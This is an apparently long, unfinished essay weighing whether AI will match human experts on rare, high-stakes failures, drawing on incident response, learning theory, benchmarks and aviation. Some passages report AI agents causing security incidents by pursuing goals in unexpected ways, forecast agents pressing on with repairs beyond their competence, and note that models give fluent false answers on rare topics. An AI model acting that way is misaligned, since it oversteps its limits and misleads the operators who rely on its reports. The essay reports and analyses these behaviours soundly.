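# Whether AI Will Match Human Experts in Rare, High-Stakes Failures

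## The question, the two arguments and four kinds of rare failure

A rare failure is a breakdown or emergency that happens so seldom that few examples are on record. For example, an airliner may lose an engine just after takeoff, or a patient may have a disease that nobody at the hospital has seen. People get little practice at handling such events, and computer programs that learn from past cases have few to learn from. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) will eventually handle them as well as human experts do is an open question in medicine, weather forecasting, road transport, finance and computing.

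In the summer of 2026, engineers who repair computer outages were publicly debating whether AI could match them in rare, high-stakes failures. AI agents, programs in which a language model runs commands and acts on the results with little supervision, were taking over routine incidents. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) wanted agents to respond first to every incident and wake a person only for something "genuinely novel". InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* reports that other engineers expect people to keep handling the rare and ambiguous failures, but with less practice than before.

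Hardly anyone disputes that AI can handle routine failures. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer at the company recalls a colleague messaging at ten at night that some 44 tests on a new service were not running. Claude, the company's AI model, found that they had vanished when someone switched on a new feature that morning. Google's *AI in SRE* describes agents being developed for complex on-call work in site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping large software systems running.

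Practitioners are less positive about AI's ability to handle harder diagnosis. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates the models as superhuman at reading logs but still weak at telling causation from correlation. In *Dear researchers*, Hochstein (2026) calls the available tools "hit-and-miss" and says their output gives engineers little indication of how far to trust it. These are practitioners' impressions, and some of the people in the dispute have a commercial interest in it. Tane is building a product on his proposal, and Uptime Labs, which hosted the discussion that InfoQ covers, offers companies practice outages for their human responders.

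### How a learning system gets its skill

Engineers fit a learning system to examples, called the training data, instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers on those examples are close to the right ones. Good answers on the training data prove little by themselves, since a lookup table could give them too. Engineers want generalization, which means correct answers on cases that were not in the training data.

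A system generalizes most easily when new cases come from the same source as the ones it learned from. For example, a system trained on many ordinary outages at one company will probably cope with the next ordinary outage there. Statisticians call the range of situations that can arise, together with how often each occurs, a distribution. A situation unlike those in the training data is out of distribution. The system may still get it right, but its accuracy on past cases is no longer a reason to expect that.

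People who argue about outages tend to confuse rare failures with out-of-distribution ones. A hardware fault that strikes one server in a million is in the distribution even if a sample of ten thousand servers contains no case of it, because collecting enough data would eventually reveal one. A fault that exists only because somebody changed the software last night is out of distribution, because no data collected before the change could include it.

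A related term, the long tail, refers to the many kinds of event that are each rare but together make up a sizable share of what happens. Suppose that a thousand kinds of fault each cause one outage in ten thousand. An engineer could go a whole career without meeting a particular one, yet together they would cause one outage in ten. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complained that developers of driverless cars used "long tail" without a clear definition, usually for the seemingly endless dangerous situations that remain after millions of test miles. They named the problem the curse of rarity, meaning that most of the data anyone collects contain almost no information about the events that matter most.

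### Why AI might lag

The case for a lasting lag begins with the claim that learned skill grows with the number of relevant examples. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk on AI in incident response, Reed cites human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's view that machine learning is excellent where the dataset is large enough but falls short on novel situations, partly because it lacks a model of cause and effect. Reed says experienced engineers do have such a model and know, for example, that a service in one cloud region can bring down another service in a different region. He adds that they learned this by going through a lot of incidents. That is also learning from examples, so his illustration supports the link between examples and skill but doesn't show that people are exempt from it.

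The next claim is that rare failures provide few examples. This is nearly true by definition within one hospital or company, but whether it is true worldwide depends on the failure.

If that were the entire argument, it would show only that AI needs time, because even rare examples accumulate. The argument therefore also depends heavily on the premise that failures that recur get repaired, so the next serious one differs from those on record. Engineers who find the cause of an outage remove it, so although the record grows over the years, much of what it describes will not happen again. The strength of this effect surely varies by field, since nobody can remove the cause of a storm the way engineers can patch a server.

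The last premise is that people can improvise, composing a response during the event from the means at hand when no prepared response fits. Fastly's *An Indispensable Pillar of Resilience*, a company blog post, says human operators can step outside the automated playbook when a failure takes an unexpected form. Courtney Nash, who studies incidents, gives an example in Google's *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems*. A conference speaker on metastable failures (breakdowns that sustain themselves after the original trigger has gone) said his team had "stumbled upon" several solutions. When Nash asked how, the answer, in her summary, was that some very smart people had turned up and worked it out.

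Stories like this show that improvisation happens, but they are weak evidence of how often it succeeds, because engineers are more willing to give talks about clever rescues than about clever attempts that made things worse. The argument still needs this premise. If people also depended on examples, a shortage would hurt both sides, and AI could match the experts by performing equally badly.

### Why AI might catch up

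Optimists reply that a program is not limited to the experience of one career, because it can learn from a pooled record, the combined experience of many people, places or machines. *Incident Management in the Age of AI*, by the vendor Traversal, promises to make the judgment of a company's most experienced engineers available "everywhere, all the time". This is advertising, but the premise that a system can learn from pooled experience is sound, provided that the records exist, their owners share them, and a case from one place is informative about another. The last condition is hard to meet in computing. As Hochstein points out, any useful tool has to fit the internal architecture of the particular system, and two companies' systems may have little in common. Airlines that fly the same model of aircraft can meet this condition more easily.

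Examples of rare failures can also come from simulation. Under US rules, airline captains return every six months for training or a proficiency check, and the scenarios include an engine failure during takeoff. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, wants software engineers to rehearse failures too. An AI system could go through far more rehearsals than any person, but somebody must first think of the failure or build a simulator faithful enough to produce it unprompted.

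A third ground for optimism is general reasoning. A system that had learned how computers work, and had not just memorised which repairs go with which symptoms, could work out how to respond to a failure it had never seen. Tane relies on something like this. His agents form several hypotheses at once and check each against the logs, the code and the history of recent changes. Palcuie's remark about causation and correlation counts against the premise, because such an agent has to find causes. But he was judging the models available when he spoke, and models have been changing from month to month.

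Finally, experts handle rare emergencies less well than the argument for a lag assumes. Shortly after TransAsia Airways Flight 235 took off, the propeller on its right engine feathered automatically, turning its blades so that they no longer produced thrust. The aircraft could fly on its left engine. According to Kalache, the crew misidentified the problem, and the plane stalled and crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. Pilots rehearse emergencies on a schedule. In fields that rehearse less, the human baseline, meaning the measured performance of experts on the same emergencies, could be even lower.

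One crash isn't enough to estimate how often crews fail. A low human baseline would make the experts easier to match, but it would not show that AI can match them. The baseline may also fall. Kalache predicts that AI will shorten the average outage but that complex outages will take much longer to fix, because engineers will no longer know their systems well. This is a version of the left-over principle in human factors, which says that automation takes the easy work and leaves the rest to people. If he is right, AI could match the experts partly because the experts had got worse.

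Much of the disagreement is about which examples are relevant. One side counts records from elsewhere, simulated failures and general knowledge of how things work as relevant examples, or as substitutes for them. The other side counts only cases that closely resemble the coming failure. Neither answer can be right for every emergency, because emergencies are rare in different ways.

### Four kinds of rare failure

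SigNoz, which sells monitoring software, asks in its newsletter whether engineers will get worse at the 5% of incidents that matter once AI handles the other 95%. The percentages are illustrative. The answer depends heavily on what makes up the 5%, and the possibilities fall into four groups.

Some failures are rare for one person but recorded many times worldwide. Engine shutdowns are the clearest case. Kalache puts the rate for modern turbine engines below one in-flight shutdown per 100,000 engine flight hours. At that maximum rate, a pilot who flies 20,000 hours in twin-engine aircraft, or 40,000 engine hours, has about two chances in three of never meeting a shutdown. A fleet of a thousand such aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate six million engine hours and about sixty shutdowns every year.

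The argument for catching up is strongest for failures like this, because the premise that examples are few is false for anyone with access to the pooled record. The argument for a lag then rests on practical doubts about whether the owners of the records will share them, whether the entries are accurate, and whether design changes have made the older ones obsolete. People also benefit from pooling, as when pilots use a simulator to rehearse engine failures that happened to other crews.

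Other failures are more extreme than anything on record but obey the same laws. Online shops face a mild version each year during big sales. TechRadar's *How AI Is transforming outage response during high traffic events* describes how these sales bring demand far beyond the everyday load. If one year's traffic is heavier than any the site has served, handling it takes extrapolation, which means giving correct answers for conditions more extreme than any in the training data.

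Pooling helps only until the event is more extreme than anything in the worldwide record. Manufactured examples help a great deal, because engineers who know the governing laws can simulate higher values than have yet occurred in nature or the market. Much then depends on whether the system has learned the law itself or only a curve that fits it over the range of past data, which people can test. This all assumes that the laws stay the same, which is doubtful. Past some level of traffic, a queue fills up or a safety limit cuts in, and components that never affected each other begin to do so, which turns an extreme version of a familiar problem into a different problem.

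That leads to failures in which familiar parts come together in a new combination. Bluesky, a social media company, had one in April 2026, and Hochstein retells it step by step:

- A new internal service began sending requests that each contained a list of fifteen to twenty thousand items.
- Each item opened its own network connection, all at the same time, and the machine ran out of ports, the numbered slots that a computer assigns to connections.
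- Error messages poured onto the disk, and the program started large numbers of extra threads to write them.
- The threads used up memory. The program kept freezing while it tried to reclaim some, and the operating system kept killing it.

An experienced engineer would know every link in that chain, but the combination was surprising, and with so much failing at once it was hard to see where it began. The company at first wrongly blamed an outside provider on its status page. The engineer Jim Calabro then got the service running before anyone had found the underlying cause. He changed the code so that each connection used a random local address from a huge range, where previously all of them had used the same one. Each address had its own supply of ports, so the shortage ended. He called the fix "insane" and removed it once the real repair was in place.

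No record can cover this group, because there are too many possible combinations. A hundred known faults yield 161,700 different sets of three, even before counting the orders in which they can strike. If a system needs examples of the whole chain of faults, the argument for a lag is easily the stronger one. But examples of the individual faults are plentiful, and a system that could reason from them to the chain would not need the chain in its training data. So the dispute here is mainly about general reasoning, and pooling and simulation matter less. Fastly warns that automation may be overwhelmed or make a wrong decision when known failures arrive in a new order, but its warning is mainly about automation that follows preset rules. Bluesky's rescue is a good example of human improvisation, but it isn't evidence that an AI agent would have failed to find the same solution.

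The remaining group contains kinds of failure with no recorded precedent. Nobody can give a current example, only a forecast or a past failure that was unprecedented when it happened. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), a reply to Tane on Lorin Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity, offers a forecast. It predicts that agents with permission to make repairs will succeed in many cases, until one day they meet an outage too complex for them, try to fix it anyway and make it worse. People will join late and have to work out both the original fault and what the agents have done, possibly while the agents are still working.

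The same post gives an example of a case that has lost this status, in which agents caused security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by pursuing their goals in ways their makers had not expected. That case now has a write-up and a conference talk, so the next incident like it will have a precedent. Failures move between the groups in this way all the time.

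When a kind of failure is unprecedented, there are no examples to pool, and a simulator contains only what its builders imagined. People have no examples either. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how human improvisation compares with machine reasoning when both are least practised, and evidence on that is the hardest to get. People who expect AI to lag are often thinking of these failures, while people who expect it to catch up tend to have recorded failures in mind, so the two sides can argue for a long time about different things.

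### What "match" and "eventually" could mean

A claim that AI will match experts might mean that it will do as well on average over rare failures. Companies report averages. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports that Krafton, a video game publisher whose engineers use AI assistance, had 107 incidents in 2024 and 24 in roughly the first half of 2026, while its mean time to repair fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3. (Junghun Kim, the engineer who presented the figures, credits the company's response process and not "AI magic".) Adding a single five-hour disaster to those 24 incidents would raise the mean to only about 22 minutes, still less than half the old figure. An average over rare failures alone would be more informative than one over all incidents, but it too can look good even when the worst case goes very badly.

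Matching experts on the worst rare failures is therefore a separate and harder claim. Kalache forecasts that outages will become shorter on average but longer when the problem is complex.

Performing reliably enough to work without people is harder still in most settings. Kim says that AI can still misjudge an incident and that an action which is difficult to undo carries too much risk, so at Krafton AI assists and a person decides. In a question-and-answer session that Salter (2026) wrote up in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, the consultant Beth Adele Long favours letting AI read a failing system but not change it. She also repeats a finding that Reed had presented, that bad AI advice lowers responders' performance much more than good advice raises it. To take invented numbers, if right advice saves ten minutes and wrong advice wastes thirty, the advice must be right more than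 three times in four to save time on average, whatever the expert's own score.

How reliable an AI system needs to be depends on the field and on who is asking. Liu and Feng cite demands that driverless cars be from 2 to 100 times safer than human drivers, which is well beyond matching them. A clinic or small company with no expert to call might reasonably accept a system that is worse than an expert.

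Tane's proposal doesn't fit neatly with these meanings. His agents work alone, but they need not match people on novel failures. They only have to recognise those failures and hand them over. Surfing Complexity objects to this part of the plan, fearing an agent that fails to see it is out of its depth and carries on. Knowing when to stop is a separate skill from handling the failure, and rare failures offer little practice at either.

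"Eventually" has a modest reading and a sweeping one. On the modest reading, systems much like today's will catch up once they have more of the same kinds of data, such as logs, patient records and miles driven. The argument for a lag is then strong for new combinations and unprecedented failures, but much weaker for failures that have been recorded many times worldwide.

On the sweeping reading, AI will catch up by some method, possibly one that nobody has invented yet. A shortage of examples can't refute that, since a future method might need very few. To refute it, a critic would have to show that people have an ability no machine could ever acquire, and the critics in this dispute mostly don't try. Fastly comes closest when it calls situational judgment "uniquely human", but it adds in the same sentence that no algorithm can "yet" fully replicate it. No failure of an existing system could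 count against the sweeping claim either, which is a weakness. To make an informative claim, an optimist has to name a method and a kind of failure, and say what result would show that the method wasn't working.

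## How many examples a learning system needs and how slowly rare ones arrive

The argument that AI will keep lagging behind human experts assumes that rare failures supply too few examples, which simple arithmetic can test. Suppose a failure has a one in 10 million chance of happening in any hour of operation. After 10 million hours, the chance of having seen it at least once is 1 - (1 - 0.0000001)^10,000,000, or about 63%, which leaves about a 37% chance that the record contains no case. Reaching a 95% chance of seeing one takes about 30 million hours, and collecting a thousand examples takes about 10 billion hours on average.

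How long it takes to accumulate 10 billion hours depends on how many machines are running. A fleet of a thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 3,300 years. A hundred million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would need four months, if somebody pooled the records. Even with cars, the worst events come slowly. Liu and Feng estimate that driverless cars as safe as human drivers would average one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

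The figure of a thousand examples is only an illustration. Some systems might need one example and others a million. (Proving that a system handles the failure reliably takes further cases again, which is a separate problem.)

### The chance that the next failure is new

Operators of real systems face a long tail of failures, each with its own unknown probability. What they would like to know is the missing mass, the probability that the next event is of a kind not yet seen. Let p_k be the probability that an event is of kind k, and let n be the number of events on record. Kind k is absent from the record with probability (1 - p_k)^n, and if it is absent, it adds p_k to the chance of a surprise. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected missing mass:

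M(n) = sum over k of p_k (1 - p_k)^n

Nobody knows the individual probabilities, but I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimated the total by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by n. To see why this works, we can remove one event at random from the log and check whether its kind appears anywhere else. If it doesn't, the event would have surprised anyone who had only the rest of the log. The Good-Turing estimate is the fraction of events like that.

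Suppose a company's log contains 2,000 incidents of 600 different kinds, and 480 of those kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 480 divided by 2,000, or 24%.

How quickly that chance falls as the log grows depends on the shape of the tail. A common assumption is a power law, in which p_k is proportional to k^(-a), where k = 1 is the most common kind and a is greater than 1. After n events, the log will contain most of the kinds with a probability above 1/n and few of the rarer ones. The probability p_k drops to about 1/n when k is around n^(1/a), so the missing mass is roughly the total probability of all the kinds beyond that point. The sum of k^(-a) from some large K onwards is proportional to K^(1 - a). Putting in K = n^(1/a) gives

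M(n) proportional to n^(-(1 - 1/a))

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) gives a rigorous version, originally due to Karlin. If a is 2, a hundred times as much data cuts the missing mass tenfold. If a is 1.25, the same increase cuts it only about 2.5-fold, and a tenfold cut would take 100,000 times the data.

The log gives a clue to which of these applies, because the share of observed kinds that have occurred only once tends towards 1/a as the log grows. In the invented log, 480 of the 600 kinds have occurred only once, a share of 0.8, which corresponds to a = 1.25. If the company went on to record 200,000 incidents, the chance that the next one was of a new kind would still be nearly one in ten.

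These estimates need an assumption about the tail. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method can estimate the missing mass to within a small percentage of its true value for every distribution, however much data it has. They constructed pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples even though their missing masses differ by a ratio of 7 to 5. The Good-Turing estimate does work for power laws. Mossel and Ohannessian also proved a parallel result for the chance that the next measurement will exceed the largest so far, which matters for failures more extreme than any on record.

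The mathematics also assumes that events are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Ben-Hamou and colleagues admit that independence may be unrealistic even for standard applications such as counting words or species. Computer outages are a worse fit because repairs and software changes keep altering the distribution. As a result, the missing mass may never get close to zero. The formula also doesn't account for severity, so a new kind of harmless glitch counts as much as an equally likely new kind of disaster.

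### Why rare examples have little effect on training

Rare failures can have little effect on a learning system even when they are in its training data, which is part of what Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. At each step of training, an algorithm works out how small changes to the system's numbers would affect its performance on each example in a batch, then averages the results. It uses this average, called a gradient estimate, to adjust the numbers.

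Suppose one driving situation in a million is safety-critical. Then about 99% of batches of 10,000 situations will contain no critical ones. The ordinary situations in those batches still shift the system's parameters in one direction or another. In Liu and Feng's model, these shifts cancel out over the long run but not exactly in any one batch, so they add noise.

Liu and Feng compared the usual gradient estimate with one that sets the contribution of every ordinary situation to zero. Both are correct on average, but if critical events make up a fraction ρ of the data, the usual estimate has at least 1/ρ times the variance of the other. If ρ is one in a million, the usual method would need at least a million times as many samples to be equally precise.

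This result assumes that ordinary and critical situations typically produce pushes of about the same size. Liu and Feng argue that this is plausible early in training, when the network's numbers are still close to random. Once the network handles ordinary driving well, the pushes from ordinary situations should become smaller, so the factor of a million probably overstates the difficulty at that stage.

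The shortage is worse because situations can differ in many ways. Driving varies with the weather, the light, the road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby. Ten such features with ten values each would give 10 billion combinations, so even a large collection of crashes would cover very few of them.

One remedy is to train only on the critical events, but they are hard to identify. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone aren't enough, because the system also needs near misses in which the car did the right thing. Much of the recording before a crash is also ordinary driving.

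Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, tried a version of this remedy on data with more than 10,000 safe situations for every critical one. At that ratio, a program that never predicted a failure would be right about 99.99% of the time, so ordinary training tends to produce programs biased toward predicting safety. They first filtered out the obviously safe situations, then trained a classifier on the harder ones, and finally adjusted it using only episodes that had ended in a critical event. This worked better than standard methods on two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and keeping a two-legged robot walking. Both tasks are much simpler than driving, but the result suggests that better training can get more out of the same few failures, though it can't supply the kinds of failure that are missing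 from the data.

### Learning from a single example

In the invented log, 480 kinds of incident had occurred only once. A system that could learn from a single case would be much less affected by rarity than one that needed a thousand, but it would have to memorise those cases. Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when data have a long tail, a system often can't reach the best possible accuracy on new cases without memorising.

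His model divides the data into many subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles, and assumes that the system doesn't know in advance how common each one is. When a subpopulation appears once among n examples, it may make up about 1/n of all cases and probably come up again, so that remembering the answer helps, or it may be an outlier that will hardly ever recur, so that remembering gains almost nothing. The system can't tell which is true from a single example, so it has to memorise outliers too to avoid missing the useful cases.

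In its simplest form, the theorem says that

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the trained system still gets wrong)

Here τ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. The full version adds similar terms for kinds that have appeared twice, three times and so on. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, where the kth most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/k. About 17% of the examples are of a kind that appears only once. If there are ten possible answers, the best achievable error is about 15%, and a system that doesn't fit its training examples well will do about 7 percentage points worse.

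Experiments on images support the theory. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorised examples from the training data made models significantly less accurate. They also found pairs of similar, unusual images where removing one from the training data caused errors on the other. According to the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, later work on language tasks is consistent with these findings, although it is unclear how far some of the theory applies to more typical datasets.

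Feldman's result partly supports the expectation that AI will catch up. If one recorded case is enough to deal with the next case of the same kind, a pooled record doesn't need thousands of each kind. But this only works if the right response is the same both times. The theorem also doesn't help with kinds that have never been seen. For those, Feldman's ideal system gives whatever answer its prior knowledge makes most likely.

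The result also points to a drawback of protecting privacy when hospitals pool patient records. Hospitals might want to share data only under differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one record can influence the trained system and so also prevents memorisation. Feldman cites an experiment in which differential privacy reduced accuracy at recognising digits in photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. In other work he cites, the errors it caused were on unusual examples, so accuracy could fall most for rare diseases.

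### Skills learned in order of frequency

Many skills probably take more than one example to learn. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why language models improve so smoothly as they get more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside them. They proposed that knowledge and skills come in separate pieces, called quanta, which a model either has or hasn't learned, and that models learn the most frequently used quanta first. The smooth improvement would then be the average of a very large number of small jumps.

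The mathematics is close to that of missing mass. Suppose the k-th most frequently used skill is needed in a fraction p_k of cases, where p_k is proportional to k^(-a), and learning a skill takes at least T examples. With D examples in total, the model learns the skills for which D × p_k is at least T, and the number of these is proportional to (D/T)^(1/a). The share of cases that need a skill it hasn't learned is then proportional to (D/T)^(-(1 - 1/a)), with the same exponent as before. Because this share depends on D and T only through their ratio, needing a thousand examples of each skill instead of one has the same effect as having a thousandth of the data.

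Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks on 500 artificial tasks. Each task was to tell whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. Some tasks came up much more often than others, following a power law. The networks learned individual tasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency with the most common first, while their average error fell smoothly.

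The evidence from real language models is weaker. In Pythia, a family of models of different sizes, the rate of improvement with size implied that a was about 1.08. The researchers also sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill. The sizes of these groups suggested that a was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. If a is between 1.08 and 1.24, the formula implies that a hundred times as much data would reduce the share of cases that need an unlearned skill by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.4.

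That would be very slow progress, but the model is speculative. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is that everything a network learns comes in separate pieces. Most of the predictions they examined improved gradually as networks grew, which could mean that each depends on many pieces or that there are no pieces. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually underestimates how fast error falls with the number of training steps. The slopes also come from ordinary text, and the distribution of outages or crashes could have a thicker or thinner tail.

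Training on the same data again doesn't fix the shortage of rare examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) assumes, in a derivation based on the quantization model, that repeated passes over the same text create no new rare skills. More computing power can help a system make better use of the failures on record, but it doesn't increase the number of different failures.

### Rare facts in current language models

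Rare facts provide a more direct test, because researchers can estimate how often a fact appears in models' training text. *RPDR* (2026) summarises an influential early result from Kandpal and colleagues (2023) as showing that even scaled-up models struggled to memorise knowledge that seldom appeared in their training data. Models have improved a great deal since then.

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 32 more recent models on 1,094 questions without letting them search or consult documents. They took the questions from web pages that a standard quality filter would have thrown out, and chose facts that sources disagreed on. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birthday as August 26, 1910, and another as August 27. A complete answer had to include every verified version and nothing false.

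The three best models failed to give any verified version on only 2.2% to 2.7% of the questions, but the highest rate of complete answers was 52.4%, from Kimi K3. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the failure rate fell from 81% in the smallest model to 8.5% in the largest, while the rate of complete answers rose from under 2% to 32%.

Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in their collection supported each version. Models gave complete answers more often when the less common version had more support. When the common version had more support, models were more likely to give at least a partial answer but also more likely to omit the less common version. Since most developers don't disclose their training data, these counts are only a rough guide to what the models were trained on.

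The low failure rate probably makes current models look better on rare knowledge than they are. Mother Teresa is well known, and the test included a version only if an authoritative source independent of the original pages, such as Wikipedia, supported it. That requirement makes the answers more trustworthy but excludes facts found in only one place. The incomplete answers may be more relevant to emergencies. If a symptom usually has one cause and occasionally another, a system that remembers only the usual cause will usually be right but will miss the rare case. This test doesn't measure whether models make this mistake as often in diagnosis as they do with birthdays.

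Other measurements show larger gaps between common and rare subjects, at least in smaller models. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) compares how accurately models write about well-known and little-known rivers, natural disasters and cars. A Llama model's score fell from 0.39 for well-known rivers to 0.15 for little-known ones, and from 0.48 to 0.18 for disasters, but hardly changed for cars. GPT-5 had the highest scores at every level of popularity. In English, giving the Llama and Qwen models search results from Wikipedia improved their accuracy on the little-known subjects. So a model can use a rare fact it hasn't memorised if someone has written the fact down and the model can look it up.

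A wrong answer about something rare can also be hard to spot. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models often answer questions about rare subjects with fluent false statements when they should express uncertainty. *TailNLG* (2026) reports that models assign lower probabilities to text about rare people and places than to text about common ones, so an operator could in principle use low probabilities as a signal to call a person. However, this would also flag plenty of correct but unusual text.

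### What one kind of failure can teach about another

The arithmetic so far treats each kind of failure as unrelated to the rest, which is a serious weakness. In the formula for missing mass, a thousand cases of one kind give no information about any other. Feldman's theorem matters most when the system can't predict well on a new kind of failure until it has seen an example. Michaud and colleagues list the independence of skills among the limitations of their model, and suggest that some skills may build on others.

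Independence is a much less reasonable assumption for failures than for birthdays, because different failures often share a cause, whereas one person's birthday can't be predicted from another's. Suppose that a thousand kinds of failure, each with a one in 10 million chance of occurring in any hour, all come from the same mechanism, such as a queue that fills faster than it empties. The mechanism would then cause a failure about once every 10,000 hours. A system that could recognise the mechanism would collect a thousand examples of it in 10 million hours, whereas collecting a thousand examples of each kind of failure would take 10 billion hours.

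The missing mass also depends on how finely people sort the failures. The company with 600 kinds of incident in its log had a 24% chance that the next would be new. If its engineers had sorted the same 2,000 incidents into thirty broad mechanisms, and each mechanism had appeared several times, the Good-Turing estimate would have been zero. The fine categories are right if the system can learn only which repair goes with which symptom, but the broad ones are right if it can learn mechanisms, because the next incident may then be new in its details without requiring new knowledge.

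Some research gives reason to expect this kind of transfer. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a system can combine rare things it has memorised separately to handle cases where they occur together. Liu and Feng suggest that future systems might learn about dangerous situations by reasoning from ordinary ones, as people seem to do when they learn to drive in under a hundred hours. They offer this as a direction for research. Existing methods of this kind build knowledge of physics into training, and Liu and Feng say that how to apply them to safety-critical systems remains an open problem.

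The limit set by the arithmetic no longer holds if what a system learned from other failures helps it with a rare one, but such transfer can also do harm. Two outages may produce the same error messages for different reasons, and a repair learned from one can make the other worse.

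## What human experts do when no procedure fits

Human experts also have few rare failures to learn from. Anyone who argues that AI will keep lagging behind them has to explain what experts rely on when they lack relevant experience, and how well it works. Psychologists know a good deal about how experts decide under pressure, but most of it concerns kinds of emergencies that the experts have seen many times.

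### Recognising a familiar emergency

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein studied how commanders of firefighting crews decide what to do when they have no time to compare options. He and his colleagues expected them to narrow the choice to two options and weigh one against the other. But as Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the commanders usually thought of only one option, and it was all they needed. Klein called the process recognition-primed decision making. It has four steps:

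1. The commander notices cues, such as how the flames are spreading, and recognises a familiar type of fire.
2. Recognition brings to mind an action that is likely to work on fires of that type.
3. The commander imagines carrying out the action in this particular building, to see whether anything would go wrong.
4. If the action seems likely to work, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, or moves on to the next most plausible action and imagines that one.

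The first two steps depend on remembering many patterns, which the commanders had learned over more than a decade. Researchers have estimated that chess masters know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. The third step requires something closer to understanding, because the commander has to predict how a fire will behave in a building that may be new to the crew.

Experts often can't describe the patterns they use. Some neonatal intensive care nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about specific cases and identified the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. One of the researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and helped turn them into a course for new nurses. So people can pool their experience too, although it takes much longer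 than copying a file.

Daniel Kahneman, Klein's co-author, had spent his career documenting the errors people make when they trust their intuition. The two expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues indicate what will happen next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting usually meets both conditions. Picking individual stocks fails the first because the market price already reflects any useful public information.

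Rare failures often meet the first condition, regularity, since a damaged aircraft still obeys the laws of aerodynamics. They fail the second, enough practice, for both people and learning systems. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports has unexpected damage. The building still obeys physical laws, but nobody has fought enough fires like that to learn how it will behave.

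An expert may not notice that no procedure fits. Some response usually comes to mind anyway, and Kahneman and Klein say that people can't tell from how it feels whether it comes from skill or from a crude rule of thumb. Klein believes that genuine experts are good at sensing when a case fits no familiar category. Kahneman was more concerned about professionals who carry their confidence over from tasks they have mastered to tasks they haven't. Both agreed that professionals are normally expert at some of their tasks and not others, which they called fractionated expertise.

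Kahneman and Klein also listed conditions for replacing human judgment with an algorithm, including a body of similar cases and a low chance that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. Rare failures often don't meet these conditions either. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which algorithms clearly beat human judges in 63 and lost in only 8. But an algorithm needs plenty of similar cases to perform that well, so the review is weak evidence about rare failures.

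### Adaptive expertise and improvisation

In 1986, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished two kinds of expertise. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can change them or invent new ones when the usual conditions don't hold. Long practice doesn't automatically turn a routine expert into an adaptive one. Hatano and Inagaki thought people were more likely to become adaptive experts if their tasks varied, they could experiment without much at stake, and those around them valued understanding more than speed. Emergency work is varied but offers few chances to experiment safely.

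Adaptive expertise is an ability, whereas improvisation is something a person does during an event. Macpherson, Breslin and Akinci (2021), in *Organizational Learning From Hidden Improvisation*, define improvisation as deliberately departing from usual procedures to carry out an immediate solution in ambiguous circumstances with the resources available. By this definition, a crew that quickly finds the right checklist isn't improvising, and neither is one that breaks a rule by accident. The solution doesn't have to work or be new to the world. The second point matters for AI because a solution that one person has to invent may already be recorded elsewhere.

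### US Airways Flight 1549

On January 15, 2009, an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people aboard survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), lets readers separate what the crew had practised from what they reasoned out and what was luck.

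Much of their response was practised. Sullenberger took the controls about 12 seconds after the birds struck, and a few seconds later he called for the double engine failure checklist. The first officer already had it out. He had just finished his training on the aircraft, so he knew where to look. The two men had no time to discuss every decision, and both credited the airline's teamwork training with letting them work closely anyway.

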